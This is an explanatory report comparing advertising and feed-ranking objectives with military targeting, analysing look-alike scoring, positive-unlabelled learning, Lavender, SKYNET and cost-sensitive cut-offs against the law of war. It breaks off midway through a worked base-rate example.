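# Commercial AI Models in Military Targeting: How Advertising and Engagement Objectives Carry Over, and Where They Fail

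## What commercial models optimise and what choosing targets requires

Armed forces use software to help decide whom and what to attack. Since the late 2010s, more and more of that software has relied on machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples rather than from a programmer. Many of the techniques, some of the data and several of the models came from companies that sell advertising, run social media feeds or offer chat assistants.

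King (2024), in *Digital Targeting*, examined how armed forces had used AI and concluded that they had used it mainly to process data for intelligence and targeting, and much less to automate weapons. One of his cases is the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which in 2022 used AI-processed data to help the Ukrainian military identify Russian targets. Artillery and rockets then hit many of them. His other case is the British Army's mass COVID testing in Liverpool in 2020. Both operations used data to decide where to act, but a wrong choice could do far more harm in Ukraine.

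Software of this kind is a decision-support system, which gathers, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides. The task closest to commercial work is target prioritisation, or deciding which possible targets to examine or attack first. Search engines and feeds do a similar job when they rank far more candidates than anyone can look at.

### Two commercial formulas

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers to make some quantity, called the objective, as large or as small as possible. What a company wants, such as a reader's interest, is usually hard to measure, so engineers choose a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as a click. A ranking model scores every item in a set so that software can sort them.

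The adverts beside search results are the simplest case. An advertiser offers a sum for each click and pays nothing if nobody clicks, so the platform's expected earnings from showing the advert once are roughly

rank score = bid × P(click)

where P(click) is the model's estimate of the probability that this user will click on this advert. Suppose a hotel chain bids $2.00 and the model gives it a 1% chance of a click, while a guesthouse bids $0.50 with a 5% chance. The chain scores 2 cents and the guesthouse 2.5 cents, so the guesthouse goes on top. In a common version of the auction it then pays just enough per click to hold its place, here 40 cents. Real systems add terms for advert quality and minimum prices.

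The model in this arrangement learns only to predict clicks, from a huge record of past showings and whether each got a click. The platform then multiplies the predicted probability by the bid, so the probability has to be numerically accurate. If the guesthouse's true click rate is 3%, its score should have been 1.5 cents and the platform has put the wrong advert first. Engineers call the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies calibration.

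A feed has no bids for ordinary posts, so the company has to decide for itself what each reaction is worth. X, formerly Twitter, published its rule in January 2026:

final score = Σ (weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ))

A model predicts how likely a reader is to take each of fifteen actions on a post, such as liking it, replying to it, lingering on it, reporting it or muting its author. The software multiplies each probability by that action's weight and adds up the results to score the post. It then makes some adjustments, for instance to stop one author from filling the screen, and shows the reader the highest-ranked posts.

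People at the company choose the weights, and outsiders have often had to guess them. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced X's 2025 code in *A Code-Level Audit of X* and found thirty weights that all defaulted to zero, because X sets the working values outside the published files. Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X's August 2026 release did include such parameters. The positive values below come from Hutchinson's (2026) *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, which relays a Business Insider analysis, and the negative values come from Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral*.

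| Predicted action | Reported weight |
|---|---|
| Sharing the post by copying its link | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or share by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31 |
| Marking "not interested" | −43 |
| Muting the author | about −59 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

(Business Today gives 8 for a follow, perhaps because a follow counts eight times as much as a like.)

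A post with a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance that the reader copies the link scores 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.12. Adding a 0.1% chance of a report lowers the score by 0.234, to −0.114, leaving aside the platform's other adjustments. X's formula therefore penalises error steeply, but the penalty is based on the reader's displeasure, and the formula has no separate term for harm to a person whom the post is about.

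The proxies are also loose. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan was glad that the 2023 formula did not predict lingering, since people pause over trashy posts that they would never choose to share. X's 2026 list includes lingering. Deliberate reactions are loose proxies too. According to Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, insults and disinformation quickly draw replies and reposts, which the model is trained to treat as signs of interest.

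### From a possible target to a strike

Military targeting has more stages than a feed, and several of them exist to stop an attack on the wrong person or thing. Practice differs between armed forces. It also differs between a strike that staff plan over weeks and one against a target that appears suddenly, when the whole sequence may take minutes. The usual order is this:

1. Finding. Analysts pick a possible target out of images, intercepted calls, phone locations, informants' reports and other intelligence.
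2. Verifying. They check that the person or object is what the first signal suggested, preferably against a source of a different kind, and compare the location with a no-strike list of hospitals, schools and other protected sites.
3. Prioritising. Staff order the candidates by their importance to the commander's plan and by how long each will stay within reach.
4. Legal review. A military lawyer advises whether the attack would be lawful, with an estimate of the civilian harm to expect from a given weapon at a given time.
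5. Approval. A commander with sufficient authority decides, and answers for the decision.
6. Strike. The crew attacks, or breaks off if the situation has changed.
7. Battle damage assessment. Analysts estimate what the weapon hit and with what effect, beginning with visible damage and going on to whether the target can still function.

A ranking model can upset this order. If it scores an entire population, it finds and prioritises candidates in one step, before anyone has verified them. The score may then reappear in the file at the verification stage, where it looks like a second piece of evidence even though it is the same score.

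### The legal rules

The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* observes that states have no global agreement on military AI. Legal limits on its use therefore have to come from the general law of war. The First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions sets out that law's rules on attacks most fully. The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, but both accept distinction and proportionality as binding custom.

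Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. An object counts as a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. A civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in the fighting.

The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Lawyers judge commanders on what they could reasonably have known before the attack, so a strike that kills nobody by luck may still have been unlawful.

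Under the rules on precautions, an attacker must meet those two duties by doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing a weapon and timing that keep civilian harm down, giving a warning where circumstances permit, and cancelling the attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive.

The Protocol requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. The United States long disputed that this presumption bound it. In 2023 the Pentagon revised its Law of War Manual to instruct commanders to presume that a person is a civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise.

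X's feed treats actual and predicted blocks differently. Before scoring starts, a filter removes all posts by authors the reader has blocked, however popular the posts are. A predicted block only lowers a post's score, so the post may still appear. The principle of distinction should work like the filter, excluding civilians as targets regardless of military value. But targeting software can only predict who is a civilian, and a system that adds this prediction to other points in a score treats the prohibition as a penalty that enough military value can outweigh.

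Proportionality involves weighing factors specific to each attack, which depend on its place, time and weapon. A score for a person does not include these factors. Attacking the same fighter may be lawful on an empty road but unlawful at home among neighbours.

A ranked list always has a top item. X's software selects the highest-scoring posts because it has to fill the screen, but a targeting staff must be free to find that nothing on the list qualifies.

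### Where the two tasks part

On an advertising platform, success means that a user clicked and the advertiser paid, both of which the platform can log. In targeting, success means that the target was lawful and the attack brought a military advantage. An accurate hit proves neither, because a missile can hit the intended building when the person inside is not the intended target.

Errors also affect different people. When an advertising model makes a wrong prediction, the platform loses a few cents and a user sees an advert for shoes they do not want. That loss gives the platform a reason to fix the model, and users who are annoyed by something in their feed can mute or report it, which provides new training data. In targeting, a false positive is a person or object wrongly marked as belonging to the sought group. The harm falls on that person and anyone nearby, and the person normally has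 no chance to see or contest the classification.

Clicks arrive within seconds and in enormous numbers, so engineers notice quickly when predictions go wrong. Analysts can take days to assess battle damage, often from the air, and may be able to confirm that a roof collapsed but not who was under it. For some strikes, nobody ever learns whether the target was correctly identified.

Commercial ranking models also face deception. Narayanan raised the risk that people would use a published formula to push some posts up and others down, and Kumari reports that X withheld the systems that predict rule violations so that bad actors could not evade them. But the people who try to game these models mostly have something to promote, and ordinary shoppers and readers have little reason to disguise their preferences. In war, the people being scored have a much stronger motive to look like someone else.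 Fighters swap phones, leave them behind or dress as civilians. As a result, models can miss fighters and also mistake civilians for them, since a civilian who takes over a fighter's old phone may also take over his record.

Commercial teams can also reverse a mistake. Narayanan notes that platforms change their weights frequently, and that Twitter had already updated its published table once by the time he wrote. A company can try a new formula on a small share of users and drop it if the results are worse. A targeting staff can take a name off the list before a strike, but afterwards it can only change the model, which does not help the person who was wrongly scored. Releasing a rough version and improving it from its failures is a sensible way to build a feed. In targeting, it would mean learning from people killed by mistake, so staff have to catch errors before the strike, during verification,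 review and approval. The people at those stages need enough time and information to disagree with the score.

### Four routes from commerce to targeting

Military users have drawn on commercial AI in four ways:

- They can borrow a method and train it on their own data, as with the look-alike ranking that resembles Lavender, an Israeli system for scoring people in Gaza as suspected fighters.
- They can use commercial data: Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that the personal data companies collect for targeted adverts, feeds and search also serves as intelligence and surveillance information.
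- They can build in a component that does one job, such as the image-recognition networks of Project Maven, which the US military launched in 2017 and on which Google worked.
- They can license a general-purpose model, one that handles many tasks, such as Anthropic's Claude inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and managing targets.

How much of the commercial objective carries over depends on what an army borrows. If it borrows only a method, it supplies its own examples and therefore its own objective. Narayanan observes that two models with different algorithms and the same training data generally behave more alike than two with the same algorithm and different data. If he is right, borrowing an advertising technique does not make a targeting system optimise for clicks. The technique still brings assumptions, chiefly that unknown members of a group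 resemble the known ones. Commercial data has no objective, but it leaves out people who do not use the apps. A component or general-purpose model retains its earlier training in its learned parameters, and further training may alter it only in part.

No known public record shows a targeting system using an advertising model with the weights it learned from clicks. Reusing one would be odd, because it predicts how likely a user is to click an advert, which is not a military question. Khlaaf and colleagues argue more broadly that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data, which is why AI companies are working with militaries to train commercial general-purpose models further on military data.

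However, the lack of public documentation is weak evidence about secret systems. Bekavac and Mayer counted 13 places where the code X chose to publish led to a model, service or setting that outsiders could not inspect, and armed forces rarely publish anything comparable about targeting software. Advertising and feed models are also getting harder to distinguish from general-purpose models. X adapted its ranking model from the published code of Grok-1, a language model, and Bekavac and Mayer quote Mark Zuckerberg saying that Meta is merging language models with the systems behind its feeds and adverts. A future general-purpose model could therefore also be an advertising model.

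## Look-alike ranking, from customers to suspected fighters

Look-alike ranking has the closest military parallel of the methods an army might take from commerce. It scores the members of a population by their resemblance to a known group, called the seed group. An advertiser's seed group is usually a list of past customers, and the aim is to find likely buyers among strangers. Facebook began offering a service of this kind, called Lookalike Audience, in 2013, according to *Digital Voodoo Dolls* (2021).

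### How advertisers find more customers

*Off-Policy Evaluation of Probabilistic Identity Data in Lookalike Modeling* (2019) describes a working system that repeats four steps:

1. It records who saw a campaign's adverts and who then converted, which means buying, signing up or doing whatever else the advertiser wanted.
2. It trains a classifier, a model that sorts cases into classes, to tell converted users from random ones.
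3. It ranks everyone who has not converted by the classifier's score.
4. It bids for advert space in front of the people near the top.

New customers join the seed group, and the process repeats. The classifier uses features, which are recorded facts about a person such as age, location or past purchases. Nobody has to specify which features matter, because the classifier learns this from the differences between the two groups.

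The cut-off is the score above which a system or its user acts. This system bids aggressively for the 10 million highest-ranked identifiers, so its cut-off depends on how many people the campaign is meant to reach. *Audience Prospecting for Dynamic-Product-Ads in Native Advertising* (2023) describes a similar method, in which someone specifies what share of the population should be eligible for an advert and the software scores a random sample of perhaps 20,000 users to find the matching cut-off. For a share of 5%, the cut-off is the score that 1,000 of the 20,000 exceed, whether or not those people want the product.

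Other systems measure resemblance directly. The one in *Real-time Attention Based Look-alike Model for Recommender System* (2019) chooses articles for "Top Stories" in the Chinese messaging app WeChat. It represents each user by an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises their habits, and calculates

score = 0.3 × similarity to the whole seed group + 0.7 × similarity to the seed users most relevant to this person

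A reader with similarities of 0.5 and 0.9 scores 0.15 + 0.63 = 0.78. WeChat then uses the score to adjust its prediction of whether the reader will click. Walmart combines the two approaches. Its system, described in *Finding Lookalike Customers for E-Commerce Marketing* (2023), first searches all customers for those similar to the seed group, then ranks them by similarity or with a separate classifier.

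The choice of approach affects who ranks highest. *Reframing Audience Expansion through the Lens of Probability Density Estimation* (2023) points out that a classifier's highest scorers are not guaranteed to be the people most like the seed group. A classifier scores people on whatever separates the seed group from everyone else. Suppose buyers of running shoes visit running websites five times a week and other people never do. A simple classifier may give its highest score to a user with fifty visits a week, although no buyer visits that often and the visits may come from a piece of software.

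### From resemblance to probability

Some of the random users treated as non-buyers in the second step would buy if they saw the advert, but nobody knows which. Positive-unlabelled learning is the branch of machine learning for this kind of training data, which consists of known members of a group and many people whose status is unknown.

A classifier trained on such data estimates P(labelled | x), the chance that someone with features x is on the list of known members. An advertiser, or an intelligence officer, would rather have P(member | x), the chance that the person belongs to the group at all. Charles Elkan and Keith Noto published the standard correction in 2008:

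P(member | x) = P(labelled | x) / c

Here c is the share of true members who are labelled. The reasoning is short. To be on the list, a person has to be a member and someone has to have found them, so

P(labelled | x) = P(member | x) × P(labelled | member, x)

If every member is equally likely to have been found, the last factor is a constant, c, and dividing a man's labelled-score by c gives his probability of membership. For example, if his labelled-score is 0.2 and the agency knows one member in four, then c = 0.25 and his probability of membership is 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8.

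Elkan and Noto also showed how to estimate c by holding back some known members during training and averaging the scores the trained model gives them. This works if the features clearly separate members from non-members. If the two groups overlap, the average is below the true c, and dividing by it makes everyone's estimated probability too high.

The correction assumes that the labelled members are a random sample of all members. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) expresses this as e(x) = c for every x, where the propensity score e(x) is the probability that a member with features x is labelled. A weaker assumption lets e(x) vary with the recorded features, in which case the correction should divide by e(x) instead of c.

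Suppose the man in the example belongs to a closely watched part of the population, where the agency already knows half the members. The classifier's output is still 0.2, but his probability of membership is now 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. He has gone from very probably a member to more likely not one. The table adds two other kinds of people, both invented.

| Kind of person | Labelled-score | Share of such members already known | Probability using c = 0.25 | Correct probability |
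|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closely watched | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Watched to an average degree | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Rarely watched | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.80 |

Dividing every score by the same c doesn't change the ranking, so an advertiser who only wants the top 10 million people can skip the correction. But when some kinds of people are more likely to be found than others, the ranking itself is wrong. It places people who are watched closely too high and members who have avoided attention too low, and changing the cut-off can't fix this.

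Bekker, Robberechts and Davis write in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) that most positive-unlabelled data has this kind of bias, for instance because the labelled cases were easier to obtain or more obviously positive. The survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) gives two civilian examples: whether people click on a search advert depends partly on where it appears on the page, and whether sick people see a doctor depends on their social position and how bad their symptoms are.

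According to the survey, a developer who understands how the labels came about can account for that in training and get an unbiased classifier. Bekker and colleagues found that allowing for a possible bias improved their classifiers even when they did not know the mechanism. But a developer who doesn't know the mechanism has to make some further assumption, because the data alone cannot show both how many people are members and what share of those members are known. A labelled-score of 0.2 could mean that 80% of such people are members and a quarter of those are known, or that 40% are members and half of those are known.

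An advertiser can find out which it is by showing the advert to a random sample of people and counting the sales. An intelligence agency would have to investigate a random sample of the population, including people nobody suspects, and establish whether each person is a fighter. Its labels also depend on where it had informants and whose phones it could intercept. If the features do not record those things, even the weaker assumption fails.

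The usual mathematics also treats everyone in the seed group as correctly labelled. This is safe for buyers, because the shop has a record of their purchases. A military system's seed group consists of people whom intelligence staff have judged to be members, and some of those judgements will be wrong or based on a loose definition of membership.

### Unit 8200's lecture and its commander's book

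In February 2023 the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence division, gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University. Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* quotes the officer, whom Israeli media identified only as Colonel Yoav, on a system that uses a list of people the military had already incriminated to locate "dangerous people". He said that during the May 2021 fighting in Gaza, his unit's AI tools helped produce 200 new targets and the unit updated the system about 150 times.

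Yoav described a process close to the advertiser's. The unit starts from the known group, identifies its members' close circles, calculates features, ranks the results and sets a threshold. The Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew sister publication Local Call obtained a recording and the slides for the investigation reproduced in AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024). The slides show software that takes in data about known Hamas operatives, learns their features and rates other Palestinians by their similarity to those operatives. Yoav added that people make the final decisions.

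Human Rights Watch (2024) identifies the technique as positive-unlabelled learning and argues that it is inadequate for deciding who is a lawful target, because applying it to a whole population involves a great many unconfirmed data points. This is too sweeping as a criticism of the mathematics, since the method can give sound probabilities when the process that produced the labels is known. But neither the lecture nor the later accounts explain how the unit corrected for the way it had found its known members, and the probabilities can be trusted only if it did.

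The feedback loop also differs, because a new buyer joins an advertiser's seed group by making a purchase, while a suspect joins a military seed group when someone in the military decides that he belongs there. If the ranking prompted that decision, and the decision is then used as fact in the next round of training, the system is partly learning from its own output. Nothing public shows whether any of Unit 8200's 150 updates worked that way.

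Unit 8200's method resembles look-alike ranking in advertising, but the evidence above does not show that the unit took it from an advertising firm. Classifiers that learn from known members of a group are also common in medicine, fraud detection and academic research, and the unit could have learned of them from any of those fields.

The most likely place to find an explicit link is *The Human-Machine Team* (2021), a book by the unit's then commander, Brigadier General Y.S. He wrote it for military officers and senior managers during a year at the National Defense University in Washington. Five sources in the unit told +972 that he was its commander, and Human Rights Watch names him as Yossi Sariel. The book draws on business writing. Sariel names Thomas Malone's *Superminds* and Paul Daugherty and James Wilson's *Human + Machine* as deep influences, and he takes his definition of prediction,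 filling in missing information, from the business book *Prediction Machines*. That definition suits look-alike ranking, where the missing information is whether a person belongs to the group.

In the introduction, Sariel says that companies such as Google have more insight into the population than Stalin had into his. He does not compare finding targets with finding customers in the introduction or the next two chapters. Human Rights Watch, rather than Sariel, likens his proposed "target machine" to a social media platform, because both analyse people's connections.

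+972 reports that Sariel's guide to building the machine refers to "hundreds and thousands" of features, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. Humans choose the first features, and the software later finds more by itself. Sariel thought armies could produce tens of thousands of targets this way while leaving the decision to attack to people.

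These features may well be more common among militants than among other people in peacetime. In war they are much weaker evidence, because families flee, phones break or run out of power, and relatives share the ones that still work. These changes would have caused a severe distribution shift (a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on) in Gaza after October 2023. Being in a chat group with a militant is no legal ground for attack, and it is also a weak sign because his cousins and neighbours are in groups with him too.

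The preface of Sariel's book has the same weakness. He imagines a human-machine team stopping the man who murdered eleven people at a Pittsburgh synagogue in 2018, who was on no watch list. The warning signs would have been an unfamiliar phone in the building, online posts attacking Jews for helping migrants, and a firearms licence. But Sariel picked them knowing who the murderer was, and he does not estimate how many other people would have set off the same alarm. (The last post, an hour before the attack, was a far stronger sign than the rest.)

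### Lavender

Lavender became publicly known in April 2024, when +972 and Local Call published the testimony of six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. All six had served in the Gaza war and said they had first-hand experience using AI to generate targets. +972 also shared their accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024), so the Guardian's coverage of the testimony does not independently confirm it.

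According to the officers, Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant in Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learns from known operatives and looks for their characteristics in the rest of the population. Nobody has said whether the scores are calibrated, meaning that 80 of every 100 people who score 80 are militants, or only rank people.

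One source, who had worked with the data scientists who trained Lavender, objected to its seed group. He said they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers, as well as employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. A model trained on such a list learns to flag people who communicate like rescue workers and officials, so it can be accurate by its labels and still pick out civilians. Other officers reported errors that fit this account: Lavender sometimes flagged police and civil defence staff, relatives of militants, men who shared a name and nickname with an operative, and people using a phone that had once been an operative's.

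Four of the officers said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, most of them junior. A senior officer whom +972 calls B. described this as the peak. He said the total kept changing because it depended on where the army set the threshold, and that on days without enough targets they attacked at a lower one. An advertiser widens an audience in the same way to reach slightly less promising customers, but B. said that a broader definition of a militant brought in civil defence personnel and police officers.

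The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people selected by Lavender and found that the system was 90% accurate. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists with little further checking.

The main problem with that test is that it is unclear what the staff counted as correct. +972 says in one passage that they checked for affiliation with Hamas, and in another that 10% of the targets were not in its military wing. Those are different standards, because Hamas also ran Gaza's government. If the staff applied the same loose definition as the training data, a civil defence worker would have counted as a correct identification. Sample size matters less, because with 300 people, chance alone would move a result of 90% by only three or four percentage points either way.

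Checking people already selected also gives no information about the militants Lavender missed, and the result holds only for the cut-off used that day. If the army had lowered the cut-off afterwards, the added names would have had lower scores and probably included more errors. So 10% of 37,000, or 3,700 people, illustrates the scale but is not a count of mistakes. For a given test error rate, the share of marked people who are wrongly marked also depends on how rare fighters are in the population.

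The Israeli military rejects the officers' account. Its own account, IDF (2024, updated October 2026), describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about operatives of armed groups in Gaza. The IDF says that it regularly updates the database and verifies the data, and that Lavender is not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. Staff, it says, may not identify someone as a person they can target solely because he appears in the database. The IDF says reports that its tools select targets autonomously, or that it uses them to strike in breach of international law, are completely false.

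The same document says that a trained analyst must identify each target under a standing order of the Intelligence Directorate, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result. A separate operational commander then decides whether to strike, after an individual assessment of the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians. The IDF says its rules do not allow strikes on a whole category of people without such assessments. It argues that the software reduces mistakes by helping analysts find the relevant intelligence quickly. In its earlier reply to +972, it denied that a kill list of 37,000 people existed.

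The two accounts conflict most over how officers used Lavender's output. The IDF's statement mainly describes what its rules require, while the officers' testimony describes what happened in the first weeks of the war. Both could be accurate if staff departed from the rules, though the officers described an approved policy rather than individual lapses. The accounts may differ less about the software itself. The IDF does not mention scores, a seed group or a threshold, but a database can hold a score, and a rule against relying on only one source still allows staff to rely on it heavily.

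Outsiders can't settle this. The officers are anonymous, but they had direct experience, and some defended the system, which makes a coordinated attack on it less likely. The IDF speaks on the record but has an obvious interest in the answer. Human Rights Watch believes the tool in the 2023 lecture was either Lavender or a related tool built on the same technology, but could not document when and where the military used it. The lecture therefore remains the firmest public evidence that Unit 8200 built a look-alike system with an adjustable threshold. The officers' testimony is the only evidence for the seed group's makeup, the 37,000 names and the 90% figure.

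### SKYNET

The US National Security Agency (NSA) had tried the method a decade earlier. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces twenty secret NSA slides, dated June 2012, about finding couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders in Pakistan. The analysts knew of a handful of couriers' phones and wanted to find others used in similar ways. They scanned about 55 million phone identities seen in Pakistan, using metadata (records of calls and locations, but not what anyone said). SKYNET differs from the close circles in the Israeli lecture because the analysts deliberately did not follow chains of calls outwards from the known couriers.

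The analysts used a seed group of seven phone identities and 80 features. A second set of slides, The Intercept's *SKYNET* document on behaviour analytics, lists some of the signs that interested the agency: rarely using a phone and only for incoming calls, often swapping handsets or SIM cards, frequently switching the phone off, and making regular trips to places of interest. Sariel's book also mentions handset swapping.

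The analysts tested the method by leaving out one courier at a time, training on the other six and checking how highly the missing one ranked. They assumed that randomly chosen Pakistani phones did not belong to couriers, much as advertisers treat random users as non-buyers. They set each version's cut-off so that it missed half the couriers, then measured its false alarm rate, the share of the random phones that it wrongly flagged. Guessing would give 50%. Comparing phones with the couriers' average profile gave 20% at best, and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, gave 0.18%.

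The analysts then enlarged the seed group. They searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", collected the mobile numbers and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. The false alarm rate fell to 0.008%, which would still be about 4,400 phones out of 55 million. Part of that improvement may be circular, because the analysts had picked the new examples for their travel and then trained a model that used travel patterns. The larger seed group did slightly worse on mean reciprocal rank, which is higher when the missing courier comes nearer the top of the list. It fell from 1/9.9 to 1/14. With only seven original couriers to find, a single phone changes the miss rate by 14 percentage points.

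The analysts also ran the models on all 55 million phones. Of the 500 highest scorers, 21 were already under NSA surveillance, compared with an average of 0.64 in a random 500. The analysts took this as a sign that they were on the right track. It does show that the model had found a pattern, but the pattern might be that of people who attract the NSA's attention, since being under surveillance does not prove membership. The slides do not establish what the other 479 were.

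According to one slide, the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's longtime bureau chief in Islamabad. The slides do not give his overall rank. A reporter who covers armed groups goes where they are and meets people who know them, so his phone can easily look like a courier's. The slide records his employer, but it also gives him a number in a terrorism database and lists him as a member of al-Qaeda. The Intercept's report, which Privacy SOS quotes, says that the US government had put him on a watch list. According to SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET*, Zaidan absolutely denied belonging to al-Qaeda. The slides do not show whether the ranking contributed to his listing or picked out a man whom the agency already suspected.

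It is also unclear what the NSA did with the results. The courier slides describe them as preliminary and mention no strike. Benton's *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* summarises a commentary that connected the programme to drone killings. The commentary relied partly on a remark by Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA and the CIA, that the United States kills people based on metadata. His remark supports the claim that metadata informed strikes, but it does not link any death to this model. The NSA did not answer when SPYSCAPE asked whether it still used SKYNET or something derived from it.

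## Error costs, rare targets and unknown outcomes

Lavender and SKYNET both ranked people, but a ranking alone does not show how far down the list to act. An advertiser stops where expected sales no longer cover the cost of the adverts. The same rule gives a very different cut-off in targeting, where a false positive could lead to an innocent person's death, as Defense One's *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense* points out.

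### Where to stop

Suppose p is the probability that a person belongs to the sought group. Acting on a true member brings a gain B, acting on anyone else brings a loss C, and doing nothing counts as zero. The average result of acting is

p × B − (1 − p) × C

which is positive when

p > C / (B + C)

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derived a more general version with separate costs for acting correctly, acting incorrectly, holding back correctly and holding back incorrectly.

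Suppose an advert costs $0.005 to show and returns $5 on a sale. The advertiser pays the $0.005 whether or not the person buys, so C is $0.005, B is $4.995 and the cut-off is 0.005 / 5 = 0.1%. It therefore makes sense to show the advert to a group in which 998 people out of 1,000 will ignore it.

For targeting, suppose that wrongly attacking a civilian is 20 times worse than missing a fighter. Then B = 1, C = 20 and the cut-off is 20/21, or about 95%. The 20 is purely illustrative, and other values give other cut-offs:

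| Loss from a wrong action ÷ gain from a right one | Cut-off |
|---|---|
| 0.001 (the advert) | 0.1% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 83.3% |
| 20 | 95.2% |
| 100 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% |

Standard learning algorithms are designed to maximize the number of correct classifications, which Elkan points out amounts to a cut-off of 50%. This treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad.

B is easy to get wrong. Elkan warns that people often measure some costs from one starting point and some from another. A planner might add 1 for each fighter hit and also subtract 1 for each fighter missed, which counts the same gain twice. B would then be 2, and the cut-off would drop to 20/22, or 91%. Even B = 1 is often too high, because a fighter left alone today may still be within reach tomorrow, after more checks. If waiting loses only a tenth of the gain, B is 0.1 and the cut-off for attacking now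 rises to 99.5%.

The cost of an error also varies from case to case. In Elkan's credit-card example, refusing an honest payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. Approving an honest payment earns 2% of it, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole sum. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment when the chance of fraud exceeds 3.8%, but a $10 payment only when it exceeds 40%.

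In targeting, the harm depends on who is nearby, which a single cut-off for a whole population does not account for. Let h be the expected harm to bystanders, which is the same whether or not the target is a fighter. The cut-off becomes (C + h) / (B + C). If B = 1, C = 20 and a bystander's death also counts as 20, a 5% chance of killing one bystander makes h = 1 and raises the cut-off to 21/21, or 100%.

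The law sets no fixed ratio for weighing one kind of error against another in the formula. Distinction allows no trade-off, the presumption of civilian status specifies no percentage, and proportionality requires weighing but sets no fixed rate. A commander therefore does not comply with the law just by reaching 95%.

A limit on bystander deaths cannot fill the gap either. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* repeats an earlier report that the army authorised killing up to 20 civilians in an attack on one junior operative. Treating that limit as an exchange rate would make a civilian death count for a twentieth of the gain from killing an operative, and the probability cut-off for identifying someone as a fighter would be 1/21, or just under 5%. Nothing public suggests that the army calculated a threshold this way, and the law would not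 permit it.

The formula is more useful in reverse, for finding the limit on C / B that a threshold implies, even if nobody discussed that limit when setting the threshold. Anyone who acts on people above a probability t is behaving as if C / B were no more than t / (1 − t). The limit is nine for a threshold of 90% and one and a half for a threshold of 60%.

### Good ranking without good probabilities

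The cut-off rule needs a probability, because optimal decisions depend on the true probability of each outcome, or at least an estimate of it (Perello Nieto, *Introduction to Optimal Decision Making*). A ranking needs only scores in the right order. Suppose three men are 90%, 60% and 30% likely to be fighters, and a model scores them 0.99, 0.96 and 0.40. The model ranks them correctly, but the man who is only 60% likely to be a fighter still passes a cut-off of 0.95.

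Elkan describes this fault in naive Bayesian classifiers, a simple, older type of model that treats every feature as independent evidence. Their scores are usually too close to 0 or 1 because they count a fact twice when two features reflect it, but they tend to rank cases correctly. Other types of model may be better or worse calibrated, and a test of ranking alone cannot show which.

The make-up of the training data can cause the same problem. Developers often add or remove examples until a rare group makes up half the training set. Elkan proved how to convert the resulting probabilities for a population with a different mix. In terms of odds, meaning p / (1 − p), the conversion is

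true odds = model's odds × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)]

where b is the share of members in the training data and b′ their share in the population. Suppose half the training examples are fighters but only 2% of the population are. The second factor is then 1/49. A score of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, which become 19/49, so the true probability is 28%.

The model's score must be about 99.9% for the true probability to reach 95%. A score of 99.5% corresponds to only 80%, so small differences at the top of the scale matter a great deal, and few training examples are likely to lie there. The conversion doesn't change the ranking, and it assumes that fighters and civilians each look the same as they did in training.

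When a score is badly calibrated, Elkan recommends experimenting to find which score corresponds to the desired probability. For targeting, staff would take people who score close to the proposed cut-off, independently establish who they are, and count how many are actual targets. If the true rate is 95%, chance alone can move the result by about four percentage points either way with 100 people, and by about two and a half with 300. By comparison, the NSA had only seven known couriers when it first tested SKYNET.

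### Finding a small group in a large population

Even a well-tested model produces many false positives when the base rate, the share of the population that belongs to the group being sought, is low. In a hypothetical territory of one million adults, 2%, or 20,000, are fighters. A model correctly flags 80% of the fighters, or 16,000 people. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 980,000 civilians, or 9,800 people. Of the 25,800 people it flags, 62% are fighters.

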